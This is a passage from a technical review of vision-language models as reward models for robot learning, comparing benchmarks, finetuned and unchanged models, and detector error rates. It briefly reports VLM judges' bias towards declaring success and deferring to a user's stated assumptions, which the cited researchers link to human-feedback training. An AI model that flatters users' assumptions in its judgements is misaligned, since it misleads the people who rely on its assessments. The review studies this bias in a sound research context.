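| Pairs, one-step prompt | 728 | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Rankings of four, Plackett-Luce | 728 | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Rankings of four, split into pairs | 728 | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Oracle | – | 86 | 100 | 88 |

The table shows a large gap between every VLM method and the oracle on two simple tasks, even with a 2026 model. The standard errors reach 20 points, so we can't conclude from it that rankings are better than pairs. With a quarter of the queries, policies trained using rankings of three pictures still opened the drawer about half the time on average, but some runs failed completely.

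### Replacing the score with a program

Xu and colleagues consider VLM scores too inconsistent from one moment to the next to serve as a reward. Their alternative, FLORA, is the method that kept working when they altered the box-opening scenes. It learns a short program from five demonstrations. A tracker follows points on the gripper and the relevant objects in three dimensions, and the program computes progress from how these points move relative to one another, without using colour, texture or background.

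GPT-4.1 first splits the task into stages and labels the demonstrations with them. It then writes several candidate programs, and a numerical search tunes the constants in each, such as the distance at which a grasp begins. Candidates score well if they identify the stages correctly, if progress rises over time and if the resulting rewards are rarely negative. GPT-4.1 then receives the results of the best candidates and writes improved versions. The search uses three of the five demonstrations to tune the constants, and the other two help detect programs that fit only those three.

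The agent doesn't receive the progress value φ directly. It receives a success reward R plus the change in progress:

R′ = R + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after an action. This is potential-based reward shaping, which speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) applies the same idea to a network trained on a VLM's preferences. FLORA adds a similar term for the highest milestone reached so far. A robot that drops an object near the end therefore keeps some credit for lifting it.

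Xu and colleagues overstate the result when they describe this as eliminating reward exploitation. The guarantee protects the best policy under R, so R has to be right. In the real world, R normally comes from a success detector, which can also have false positives.

In the original simulated scenes, FLORA's ranking of attempts had a correlation of 0.80 with the true ranking, compared with 0.53 for ReWiND. Policies trained with FLORA succeeded 96% of the time on four easy tasks and 42% on four hard ones, nearly double the next-best method's rate. On a real robot arm, FLORA was the only method that learned to unscrew a light bulb within an hour, succeeding in 9 of 20 attempts.

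These results depend on the program as well as the tracking. When Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network that used the same tracked points, the ranking correlation fell to 0.60, although the network's scores rose almost perfectly with time. The program also depends on varied demonstrations. On one task, when the five demonstrations covered only an eighth of the range of positions, the ranking correlation in scenes with moved objects fell from 0.92 to 0.17.

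### What a new task still requires

| Method | What it learns for a new task | What people provide | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo2Reward | An instruction | 3 to 10 demonstrations with success labels | 1,000 proposed instructions, each tested on every clip |
| VITA | Temporary weights for each video | A description | One small update per frame |
| RL-VLM-F | A reward network | A description and a suitable camera view | Hundreds or thousands of VLM queries |
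| FLORA | A program and its constants | Five demonstrations, the relevant objects and a success signal | 1 to 8 hours of search |

In Demo2Reward and RL-VLM-F, the VLM stays general, but the part fitted to each task is specific to that task. RL-VLM-F trains its reward network from scratch for every task, using only images from that task. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that Demo2Reward's instructions could overfit to the demonstrations if the scene changes. FLORA's programs transfer better, but only between versions of one task, such as opening different boxes. They also penalise a robot for pulling back a jammed peg to try again, because they are based on the assumption that progress never has to be undone.

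VITA comes closest to staying general while needing little work for each task. It does this by training on thousands of demonstrations in advance, so it is more like a small general reward model than a way of adapting to one task.

A description alone may also not be enough. Katkuri and colleagues had to try several tasks and camera positions before finding ones the VLM could judge, and grasping was the hardest for it to judge. In early tests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL produced no successful policy even for reaching a target. They could recognise these failures because Meta-World checks success automatically, whereas a user with a new task would have to watch the robot or label some pictures.

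## When an unchanged model gives no learning signal

A reward model can score every episode and still give the policy no learning signal. The signal depends on how much higher the model scores success than failure, and a success detector is the simplest example.

### How much more a success earns

Suppose a detector rewards a share t of the episodes that really succeed and a share f of those that really fail. A policy that succeeds with probability p then earns, on average,

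p·t + (1 − p)·f = f + p·(t − f)

Suppose a detector gives a reward of 1 when it accepts an attempt and 0 otherwise. If it accepts a fraction t of successes and a fraction f of failures, a policy that succeeds with probability p has an expected reward of f + p(t − f). Only the second term depends on p, so the learning signal is proportional to t − f. A detector that accepts 99% of both successes and failures gives no signal.

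If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, 1,000 episodes contain 50 successes and 950 failures. A lenient detector with t = 0.9 and f = 0.8 rewards 45 of the successes and 760 of the failures, so only 5.6% of the rewarded episodes are real successes, hardly more than in a random sample. A strict detector with t = 0.6 and f = 0.02 rewards 30 successes and 19 failures, so 61% are real. The strict detector misses far more successes, but its gap, t − f, is 0.58, compared with 0.10 for the lenient one.

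Du and colleagues evaluated their finetuned Flamingo by balanced accuracy. The gap t − f is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so unchanged Flamingo's 50% is a gap of zero, and the finetuned version's 59.3% on new tasks is a gap of 0.19.

Statisticians call t − f Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed its effect on a common way of training language models. The model writes several answers to each question, a checker rewards some of them, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. A right answer then beats a wrong one, on average, by

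(t − f) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the average reward from the first formula. For the policy with a 5% success rate, this comes to 0.25 with the lenient detector and 2.7 with the strict one.

The analysis predicts that wrong answers disappear if t − f is positive, that the policy drifts if it is zero, and that wrong answers come to dominate if it is negative. Rad and colleagues tested this by deliberately corrupting the rewards of a small language model learning to write Python. As predicted, its accuracy rose when t − f was positive and fell when it was negative.

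The gap can also be negative in robot tasks. When Gumbsch and colleagues used the unchanged Qwen3-VL as the reward model for the nut and peg task, the gap was about −0.05, which fits the robot arm's failure to learn the task.

A low t does less damage than one might expect, provided that f is even lower. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a checker rejected every answer in English. One language model learned to answer in Chinese, after which its accuracy improved. But a checker that rejects everything in some domain gives no signal there. The unchanged Qwen3-VL, for example, rejected every clip of pulling a box with a stick.

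False positives do more harm than missed successes, even when the gap t − f is the same. A detector that rewards every success and 40% of failures (t = 1, f = 0.4) has a gap of 0.6, as does one that rewards 60% of successes and no failures (t = 0.6, f = 0). If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, the first detector rewards 380 failures in every 1,000 episodes and the second rewards none. The normalised advantage of a success over a failure is 1.2 with the first detector and 3.5 with the second.

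Experiments also suggest that false positives harm learning more than missed successes do. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) flips correct rewards at random during training and finds false positives much more damaging. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), a reward with false positives slowed learning in the game Montezuma's Revenge more than having no reward for following instructions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers for language models, reports a similar pattern in the Python experiments. With a gap of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were missed successes and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when rewards were correct.

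The values of t and f often change as the policy does, although the argument so far assumes they stay fixed. The value of f is an average over the failures the policy currently produces. If the policy starts producing a kind of failure that the detector accepts, training makes that failure more common, and f rises. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, the share of wrong answers that a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. A gap between t and f measured before training therefore gives only the direction in which learning starts.

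A positive gap does not guarantee successful training, even when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards for a fixed share of mathematics questions. One language model reached 72% accuracy with 40% reversed (a gap of 0.2), close to the 76% it reached with correct rewards. Another collapsed with only 30% reversed, although a gap of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

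### CLIP's limits in 2023

For a graded score, the average scores of successes and failures take the place of t and f. Rocamonde and colleagues measured how well CLIP separated the two with the EPIC distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which Adam Gleave and colleagues had introduced in 2021 to compare reward functions without training a policy on either. The calculation first puts both rewards into a standard form, which removes differences that cannot change the best policy, such as a constant added to every reward. It then takes their correlation ρ. The distance is 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. If the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, Rocamonde and colleagues show that

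ρ = (σ_true / σ_CLIP) · (average CLIP reward in goal states − average CLIP reward in other states)

where σ_true and σ_CLIP are the standard deviations of the two rewards. The bracket is the graded version of t − f. Dividing by σ_CLIP makes the scale irrelevant, which is useful because CLIP's scores have no unit. By the same formula, the lenient detector has an EPIC distance of 0.69, almost the value for an unrelated reward, and the strict one has a distance of 0.46.

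Rocamonde and colleagues computed this distance for four sizes of CLIP on the kneeling task and trained humanoids with each. The distance shrank almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. However, the success rate was 100% with the largest model and 0% with each of the three smaller ones, even though the reward from the third-largest agreed fairly well with human labels.

They note that such jumps are hard to predict. Part of the reason may be that the EPIC distance was computed on pictures from policies trained with the largest model. A policy trained with a smaller model can reach states that those pictures don't include, and the smaller model may score those states too highly. Each success rate also comes from only two training runs. Baumli and colleagues saw agents in their simulated home improve more gradually with CLIP's size, so the jump is not a general rule.

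The appearance of the scene mattered almost as much. In the simulator's original colours, the humanoid knelt in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours for the robot and background raised this to 91%. Replacing the camera that followed the robot with a fixed one, angled slightly down, brought it to 100%. The robot's body, the task and the sentence did not change.

Rocamonde and colleagues plotted CLIP's reward against the car's position in the hill-climbing task. With plain, unrealistic images, the reward was highest roughly at the top of the hill, as it should be, but it was so irregular on the way up that no policy learned the task. With a textured mountain and regularisation, the reward curve resembled the slope of the hill. A reward can therefore identify the finished state correctly and still give too little guidance on how to reach it.

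The agent learned to balance the pole without new textures. To make sure this success came from CLIP, Rocamonde and colleagues removed the task's usual rule that ends the episode when the pole falls. Under that rule, any positive reward, even a constant one, teaches the agent to keep the pole up, because a longer episode earns more reward. Such rules can make a useless reward look good, so anyone testing a reward model in a simulator should check for them.

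Even with these changes, the humanoid did not reliably learn to put its hands on its hips, cross its arms or stand on one leg. Regularisation made little difference to these poses at a strength of 0.2 and made the results worse at 0.4 and 0.6. Hands that touched without crossing counted as a failure, so the 0% success rate for crossed arms may include some near misses.

A better reward might address only some of the suspected causes of failure. Finetuning or a better model might help if CLIP can't tell crossed arms from ordinary standing, but no reward will make the humanoid stand on one leg if its round feet can't balance that way.

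### Goals in words and goals in pictures

Using language to specify the goal can itself be the problem. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP on recordings of a simulated robot turning knobs and opening cabinets and a microwave in a kitchen, in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* They ranked the frames by how well each matched a goal and counted how many of the top 25 actually showed the goal state.

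The goal took four forms. For goals given as pictures, the change from the first frame to the current one had to resemble the change from, say, a photo of a closed microwave to a photo of an open one. The table gives the average percentage of the top 25 frames that were correct.

| Form of the goal | Recordings of the task alone | Recordings of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the same scene | 90.8 | 77.3 |
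| Photos from the internet | 60.7 | 37.0 |
| Drawings | 41.9 | 16.7 |
| A sentence | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| Random choice | 11.4 | – |

When the goal was a sentence, the frames CLIP scored highest were no better than frames chosen at random. One cabinet door task reached 46%, but no other task exceeded 8%. The same image encoder processed the frames in every row, so it evidently encoded whether the microwave was open, but CLIP failed to match that information to the sentence.

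This result differs sharply from the humanoid results a year later. Cui and colleagues used the original CLIP, which is smaller than the model used to train the humanoid to kneel, and model size determined the outcome in the humanoid experiments. An open microwave also takes up only a small part of a kitchen image, whereas a kneeling robot can fill most of the frame.

Using photos from the internet as goals is an easy remedy, since nobody has to perform the task to produce them. Cui and colleagues used such photos to assign rewards to recorded attempts, then trained a policy on those attempts. It earned 91% of an expert's return, compared with 81% for a policy that imitated the same recordings without rewards. But the method works poorly if the robot's arm blocks the view, or if the goal and the start differ only in an object's position. On hand-held videos of people opening things, CLIP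 did little better than chance even with pictures as goals.

### Progress that never happened

Current generative VLMs understand sentences far better than CLIP did, but their tendency to report progress in failed attempts raises f towards t.

Memmel and colleagues showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a reward at each time step. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed from one frame to the next and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. Because this reward measures movement, a robot could receive much the same reward for folding the shirt, unfolding it or waving its gripper above it.

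The researchers blame training on human feedback, which they think makes models reluctant to contradict a user's assumptions. The single shirt example can't establish that, but they also saw the bias affect a real robot. The robot had to put fruit in a bowl, but its starting policy kept grasping an ice cream cone and succeeded only 10% of the time. *TOPReward*'s reward, the probability of the word "True", was high for both the cone and the banana. After training on this reward, the policy succeeded 5% of the time. Describe and Assess, which withholds the instruction while the VLM describes the video, gave no reward for the cone, and the success rate rose to 100% in about 90 minutes.

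Memmel and colleagues ran their own method on Gemini 3 Flash but ran the rival on an open model with 8 billion parameters, so some of the difference may come from the models.

*TOPReward* itself reports much better separation between successes and failures, measured on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure. The unchanged Qwen3-VL reached 0.939 with 8 billion parameters and 0.965 with 32 billion, while the finetuned *Robometer* model reached 0.930. These scores combine several prompts, including a yes-or-no question about the whole video, so they differ from the plain reward that failed with the fruit.

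The kind of failure probably matters too. For the kitchen robot, only the score for the ice cream cone mattered. A detector that rejects most failures in a benchmark can still accept the one mistake that a particular policy keeps making.

Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 can score a robot too high or too low. It gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding the toy monkey above the towel, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened the drawer as asked.

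A user can often reduce the bias without training by requiring a higher probability of "yes". *VLAW* (2026) has a VLM judge whether an attempt succeeded, and counts the attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled attempts, this produced far fewer false positives than accepting every "yes". The VLM was a finetuned Qwen3-VL, so a little finetuning doesn't necessarily remove the bias. A higher threshold also rejects some real successes, but that is usually acceptable when the policy mostly fails.

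### When finetuning may be needed

These cases suggest five conditions in which an unchanged model may give too little learning signal. For most of them, researchers have tried a less demanding remedy than finetuning.

| Condition | Cheaper remedy | Did it suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| The images look unlike the model's training data | Realistic textures, a better camera position | Yes, for kneeling and for the hill-climbing car |
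| The difference is too fine for the model | A larger model, other prompts, regularisation | A larger model did for kneeling; nothing tried did for crossed arms |
| The frames don't show success | More frames, judged as a sequence | Yes, in one example, with Describe and Assess |
| The model is biased towards success | Withholding the instruction, a higher threshold, a better instruction | Often, though no remedy works everywhere |
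| Speed limits the model's size | Scoring finished episodes instead of single steps | Yes on real robots, less often in simulators |

A user who controls a simulator's textures can easily make its images more familiar to the model, but changing how a finished game or a factory looks is harder. In Minecraft, for example, agents learned several tasks with MineCLIP but none with unchanged CLIP.

The case for finetuning is strongest when a task depends on fine differences. Both *TOPReward* and Memmel and colleagues list precise spatial relations among the weaknesses of their methods, and neither offers a remedy. Finetuned models have handled such differences, as Mahmoudieh and colleagues showed with stacked blocks and Du and colleagues with gears. But the difference has to be hard for the model to detect. A VLM could tell 14.8 grams of coffee from 16.0 because the scale displayed the weight,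 although the two heaps of beans must have looked nearly identical.

Finetuning can't help if the evidence is missing from the frames. Memmel and colleagues recorded a robot that had to hit the Enter key, where the only sign of success was a change on a screen that the final frame didn't show. Describe and Assess received the whole sequence and scored the successful attempt near 1 and a very similar failure near 0. *Robometer*'s finetuned model gave both nearly the same score, and RoboReward scored the failure as a success. For such tasks, it makes sense to move the camera or supply more frames before training anything. Memmel and colleagues supplied more frames for their own benchmark, keeping one frame in 60 instead of a fixed eight per video.

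Slow scoring can rule out the larger models that would have worked. Rocamonde and colleagues trained each humanoid for 10 million steps. *Reward-Zero* reports 5 milliseconds per frame for CLIP, and at that speed, scoring every step one after another takes about 14 hours. Methods that first write a caption take 2 seconds per frame, or about 230 days in total. Running many copies at once shortens this, but few users can run hundreds.

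Scoring whole episodes reduces the number of model calls. Describe and Assess took 24 to 58 seconds per recording across four versions of Gemini, which is tolerable on a real robot that makes a few dozen attempts an hour. The humanoid's 10 million steps made up 100,000 episodes, which would still take four weeks to score one at a time at 24 seconds each. For such simulators, finetuning a small, fast model on labels from larger ones, as Lee and colleagues did for RoboReward, may be the only practical way to use the larger models' visual abilities.

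A user can check for most of these problems by estimating t and f from labelled episodes. With 20 successes and 20 failures, the standard error of t − f is about 0.11 for both the lenient and the strict detector. That is small enough to distinguish the strict detector's gap of 0.58 from zero, but not the lenient detector's gap of 0.10. The failures should come from the policy being trained, and the user should repeat the check as the policy changes.

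Successes may be harder to find, because a new policy often has none. A person can demonstrate the task on a robot, and in a simulator it may be enough to set up the finished state by hand. For example, one could pose Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid on one leg and compare CLIP's score for that image with its score for ordinary standing. If the pose scored clearly higher, the problem would probably be the round feet or the policy's search, and finetuning the reward model would be unlikely to help.

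## Accuracy on tasks the reward model has not seen

Three benchmarks with many labelled recordings now have results for both finetuned and unchanged VLMs. They allow a broader comparison than a user can make by labelling 40 episodes to test one reward model on one task. The benchmarks differ in how new their tasks are. In the first, the instructions are new, but the finetuned models have trained on the same robots, often in the same rooms. The second adds new rooms and several new robots. The third is a small set of tasks that depend on counting, reading and common sense. Finetuning should help most where a new task resembles the training data, and the results roughly match this expectation.

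### Average error and ranking

The first benchmark uses the mean absolute error (MAE). For N recordings with correct scores rᵢ and predicted scores r̂ᵢ, both from 1 to 5,

MAE = (|r̂₁ − r₁| + … + |r̂_N − r_N|) / N

If a model scores a perfect attempt 4 and a complete failure 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, it is off by 1 and by 2, so its mean absolute error (MAE) is 1.5. A model that always answers 3 would have an MAE of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. An MAE near 1 is therefore not much better than giving every video a 3.

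The other two benchmarks use Kendall's τ, which compares attempts at the same task in pairs. Let C be the number of pairs that the model puts in the right order, D the number it puts in the wrong order, and P the total number of pairs. Then

τ = (C − D) / P

Pairs with equal scores count only towards P. Suppose a failed, a mediocre and a good attempt get scores of 2, 2 and 5. Two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is tied, so τ is 0.67. Without ties, a τ of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order, and a τ of 0.13 means that 56% are, which is barely better than guessing.

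MAE and τ can disagree. If the correct scores for three attempts are 1, 2 and 4 and a model gives 2, 3 and 5, its MAE is 1 but its ranking is perfect. A policy can usually learn from such a reward, because better behaviour still gets a higher reward. But τ ignores the size of the gaps, so a pair of attempts scored 0.50 and 0.51 counts as much as a pair scored 0 and 1. It also penalises models that can give only five different scores, because they produce more ties.

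### The same model before and after finetuning

Lee and colleagues built their benchmark, RoboRewardBench, from the data they had set aside for testing. It has 2,831 recordings from 23 datasets, and a person checked each recording's score. They tested 22 models. The table shows eight of them, with the overall MAE and the MAE on the real attempts from RoboArena.

| Model | Finetuned by Lee and colleagues | Whole benchmark | RoboArena |
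|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | Yes | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | No | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | Yes | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | No | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | No | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | No | 1.032 | 0.929 |

The most informative comparison is between Qwen3-VL 8B and RoboReward 8B, which is the same model after finetuning. The error fell by 25%, from 0.892 to 0.665, and this improvement must come from the extra training because the model's size and design stayed the same.

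On RoboArena, however, the error fell by only 9%, from 0.847 to 0.768. The other datasets contain only manufactured failures, like those RoboReward was trained on. The RoboArena figure is therefore probably a better guide to how much finetuning helps with real failures, at least on a familiar robot.

GPT-5 mini's second place may also overstate its accuracy, because Lee and colleagues used it to describe the videos, plan the alternative instructions and reject examples whose scores it judged wrong. The people who checked the test set saw its reasoning too. Manufactured examples that GPT-5 mini would misjudge were therefore unlikely to get into the benchmark, which may be why it did better than the larger GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.1 (0.901) and GPT-5.2 (0.887). On RoboArena, where the scores came from people, GPT-5 mini was less accurate than both RoboReward models and even the unchanged Qwen3-VL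 8B.

RoboReward benefits from the same bias, because it was trained on labels that GPT-5 mini had approved. Its narrow lead over GPT-5 mini on the whole benchmark is therefore weak evidence of which would be better elsewhere.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 came eleventh, although Google DeepMind had trained it on robotics data and designed it to estimate progress, among other things. It did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.902), a general-purpose model from the same company. General training on robotics data evidently doesn't guarantee accurate rewards.

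Wu and colleagues got smaller gains from finetuning the same Qwen3-VL 8B. The share of progress scores within 0.2 of the label rose from 42% to 51%. Always answering 0.5 would get 45% if the eleven labels were equally common. Their model scored progress from one or two frames, with labels based on elapsed time, while RoboReward was given whole episodes, so the benefit of finetuning probably depends heavily on the input and the labels.

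### Errors by robot and scene

MAE varies widely across the 23 datasets. The table shows it for seven of them, along with the number of training examples RoboReward had from each.

| Recordings | Training examples | RoboReward 8B | Unchanged Qwen3-VL 8B | GPT-5 mini | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing objects (UCSD) | 2,384 | 0.100 | 0.540 | 0.480 | 0.750 |
| Toy blocks, drawers and lights (Freiburg) | 2,856 | 0.473 | 1.385 | 1.077 | 1.176 |
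| Reaching past an obstacle (LSMO) | 97 | 0.493 | 1.423 | 0.676 | 0.521 |
| Coffee, toast and dishes (Stanford) | 507 | 0.890 | 1.000 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| Kitchen objects (UCSD) | 393 | 0.947 | 0.895 | 0.832 | 1.326 |
| Table setting and coffee (Austin) | 167 | 1.200 | 0.700 | 0.317 | 0.300 |
| Unfolding a towel with two arms (Tokyo) | 161 | 1.394 | 1.085 | 1.592 | 2.070 |

Every model does well on some datasets and badly on others. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's scores are off by only 0.3 on average when a robot sets a table, but by more than 2 when two arms unfold a towel. Always answering 3 would give a smaller average error on the towel task, because 3 is never more than 2 away from the correct score.

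Finetuning made the model less accurate on the last three datasets in the table. On the Austin recordings, its error rose from 0.700 to 1.200. RoboReward had few training examples from these three datasets. Finetuning reduced the error on all 17 datasets with more than 400 training examples. Among the six datasets with fewer, the error fell on two, stayed the same on one and rose on three.

This suggests that RoboReward learned a lot about particular robots and scenes, and that this knowledge doesn't always transfer to others. The evidence is limited, because each of the six small datasets has fewer than 100 test recordings, and results on the obstacle task improved greatly with only 97 training examples. Still, a finetuned model may not be more accurate than its base model on an unfamiliar robot.

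The overall ranking also depends on the averaging method. Lee and colleagues weight every dataset equally, although RoboArena has 1,000 recordings and the smallest dataset has 19. If every recording counted equally, the error would be about 0.70 for RoboReward 8B and 0.76 for GPT-5 mini, giving RoboReward 8B a larger lead than in the official results. But GPT-5 mini was more accurate on 12 of the 23 datasets. Someone choosing between them would learn more from the results on the dataset closest to their own robot than from the overall score.

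### New robots and new rooms

The 976 new recordings in *Robometer* are a harder test because no model has seen the scenes. The table gives Kendall's τ and the correlation between the scores and time in successful attempts.

| Model | Training for rewards | Kendall's τ | Rise with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | None | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL 8B | None | 0.13 | 0.40 |
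| VLAC 8B | 300,000 recordings | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | 100,000 recordings | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| RoboReward 4B | 45,072 scored episodes | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| RoboReward 8B | 45,072 scored episodes | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Robometer 4B | 1 million recordings | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Most of the finetuned models did much better than the two unchanged ones. The exception is VLAC, a model trained both to control robots and to judge their progress, which did worse than either. Robo-Dopamine ran without the goal picture it was designed to use, so it might normally do better.

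RoboReward 8B ranked attempts no better than the 4B version here, although its error on RoboRewardBench was much smaller. The larger model's extra accuracy was apparently specific to the data on which Lee and colleagues trained and tested it. Ties may also have lowered both models' results, which would be partly fair because a policy learns nothing from two attempts with the same reward.

The benchmark's developers also tested whether models could detect failures in 100 recordings of one robot in unfamiliar scenes, 70 of which showed failures. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged attempts that had failed with the share of failures that the model flagged. Averaged over seven tasks, Robometer scored 0.81, RoboReward 4B 0.74 and unchanged GPT-5 mini 0.33. GPT-5 mini scored 0.89 for moving a computer mouse but 0 for pulling out a tissue, where it correctly flagged no failures.

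The finetuned models clearly outscored GPT-5 mini, but flagging every recording as a failure would give an F1 score of about 0.82 if all 100 recordings were pooled. The result shows that GPT-5 mini missed many failures, which fits the bias towards success in other tests. It is much weaker evidence that the finetuned models would accept real successes.

### When an unchanged model comes out ahead

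*TOPReward* reports the opposite result with an unchanged 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. On 497 successful attempts from the paper's own benchmark, the rank correlation between the model's scores and time was 0.942, compared with 0.858 for Robometer. On recordings from Open X-Embodiment, the correlations were 0.874 and 0.838, respectively. These differences are modest but notable, because the unchanged model had no training on reward labels.

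One reason for the disagreement is that these recordings show only successes, while the unchanged model did worst when it had to rank good and bad attempts.

Prompt details probably matter as well. On the same set of new robots and rooms, *Robometer* reports a correlation with time of 0.40 for TOPReward, while Memmel and colleagues report 0.796. The scores for GVL also differ, at 0.21 and 0.855, but *Robometer* ran it with GPT-5 mini and Memmel and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the gap for TOPReward may come from the extra chat markup that had lowered its scores in earlier tests, or from a different formula for the correlation. A user who gets poor scores from an unchanged model should therefore check the prompt format before concluding that the model needs finetuning.

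The papers also disagree about which models take the instruction into account. *TOPReward* scores 20 videos against 20 instructions, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 for each video and each instruction, and measures how much weight falls on the correct pairs, where chance would give 0.05. The unchanged 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.420, the 32-billion-parameter version 0.376 and Robometer 0.149. But in tests reported in *Robometer* and by Memmel and colleagues, the finetuned models separated right from wrong instructions better than TOPReward did.

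Converting the scores into weights may explain part of this. Suppose a model gives each video 0.9 with its own instruction and 0.3 with each of the 19 others. It scores the right instruction highest every time, but if these scores serve as the weights, only 0.9/6.6, or 0.14, of the total falls on the correct pair. A low figure can therefore mean that the model gives wrong instructions partial credit rather than that it confuses them with the right one. For training a policy, the gap between the right instruction's score and the others matters more than its share of the total.

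### Describe and Assess against finetuned models

Memmel and colleagues developed Describe and Assess, a method in which a VLM describes the video before judging it. They tested it on both of these benchmarks and on a new one they made, which has 54 recordings of a two-armed robot attempting 14 tasks, such as spelling "MAP" with blocks, unplugging only the white cable and pouring half a cup of cola. Half of the recordings show failures. Each task has ten differently worded instructions, to test whether the scores depend on the phrasing.

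The table shows the results on their own recordings and on RoboRewardBench. Higher τ and lower MAE are better. The plain prompt, GVL and Describe and Assess use Gemini 3 Flash unless the table lists another model.

| Method | Finetuned | τ on the 54 recordings | MAE on RoboRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | No | 0.24 | 1.80 |
| GVL | No | 0.27 | 1.34 |
| Plain prompt | No | 0.44 | 0.92 |
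| RoboReward 4B | Yes | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Robometer 4B | Yes | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Describe and Assess | No | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Describe and Assess with GPT-6 Astra | No | 0.79 | 0.63 |

On the benchmark from *Robometer*, Describe and Assess scored 0.714 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.648 for Robometer. Describe and Assess has the best score in the table on both sets of recordings, and it also beats the best finetuned model on the third benchmark.

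The claim that Describe and Assess leads all three benchmarks needs qualifying, because on RoboRewardBench it ties with a plain prompt to GPT-5.5 set to reason for as long as possible. Memmel and colleagues list both at 0.63. Their comparison with Gemini 3 Flash also leaves out the larger RoboReward model, whose error of 0.665 is lower than Describe and Assess's 0.70.

Memmel and colleagues' own benchmark is small. Comparing each successful attempt with each failed attempt at the same task gives only 53 pairs, so the lead of 0.11 over Robometer amounts to about three more pairs in the right order. The ten wordings make the scores less dependent on one sentence, but they don't add new robot behaviour. The tasks also require counting, reading and knowledge of everyday objects, which favours large general models. Choosing such tasks is reasonable if users will want them, but a benchmark of inserting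 pegs into holes might rank the models differently.

The number of frames may have mattered too, because the longer recordings contained more than the eight frames that Robometer had trained on.

The larger problem is that the methods use different base models. Robometer and RoboReward 4B are finetuned versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, while Describe and Assess used Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-6 Astra, which are more capable closed models. The plain prompt helps separate the effect of the base model from that of the new prompts. With the plain prompt, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.44 on the new recordings, about the same as RoboReward and well below Robometer. So a better base model didn't beat the best finetuned model there without the gain of 0.23 from the new prompts. But this doesn't show that the new prompts would beat finetuning on the same base model. Testing that would require running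 Describe and Assess on the small Qwen3-VL, which might leave out details in the describing step that the judging step needs.

On RoboRewardBench, the prompt also included the benchmark's five-step scoring rubric and advice on when to give a 3 or a 4. Memmel and colleagues tested the components of their method separately only on the *Robometer* benchmark, so some of the improvement from 0.92 to 0.70 may come from the advice rather than from describing the video first.

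There is also evidence that withholding the instruction doesn't always prevent false reports of success. After Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that failed to open a drawer, Lee and colleagues asked it to "describe the video in great detail", without mentioning the task. The model still wrote that the gripper closed around the handle and pulled the box back, neither of which the video clearly showed. They think it filled the gaps with what usually happens when a robot reaches for a handle. The judging step can't detect errors in the description because it doesn't receive the images.

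Ranking the methods by correlation with time gives a different order. On the new recordings, the plain prompt came first (0.962), followed by Robometer (0.945) and Describe and Assess (0.914). The order was the same on the *Robometer* benchmark.

### Whether better base models make finetuning unnecessary

In the January 2026 results for RoboRewardBench, no unchanged model was as accurate as RoboReward 8B. A few months later, GPT-5.5 reached 0.66 with a plain prompt, about the same as RoboReward's 0.665, and 0.63 with more reasoning. Even allowing for the benchmark's biases, this supports the view that unchanged models can catch up with finetuned ones as they improve. However, GPT-5.5 is far more expensive than RoboReward, which has only 8 billion parameters.

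Open models have improved too. The unchanged Qwen3-VL 8B had a smaller error than the largest model of the previous generation, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, whose error was 0.991. Size mattered less within the new generation. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had an error of 0.903, slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter version.

The upward trend of Describe and Assess across 28 models supports the same conclusion. Its highest score on the *Robometer* benchmark, 0.734, came with Gemini 4 Argon, which Google may have trained on the benchmark's recordings. GVL also improved with its base model, but much more slowly.

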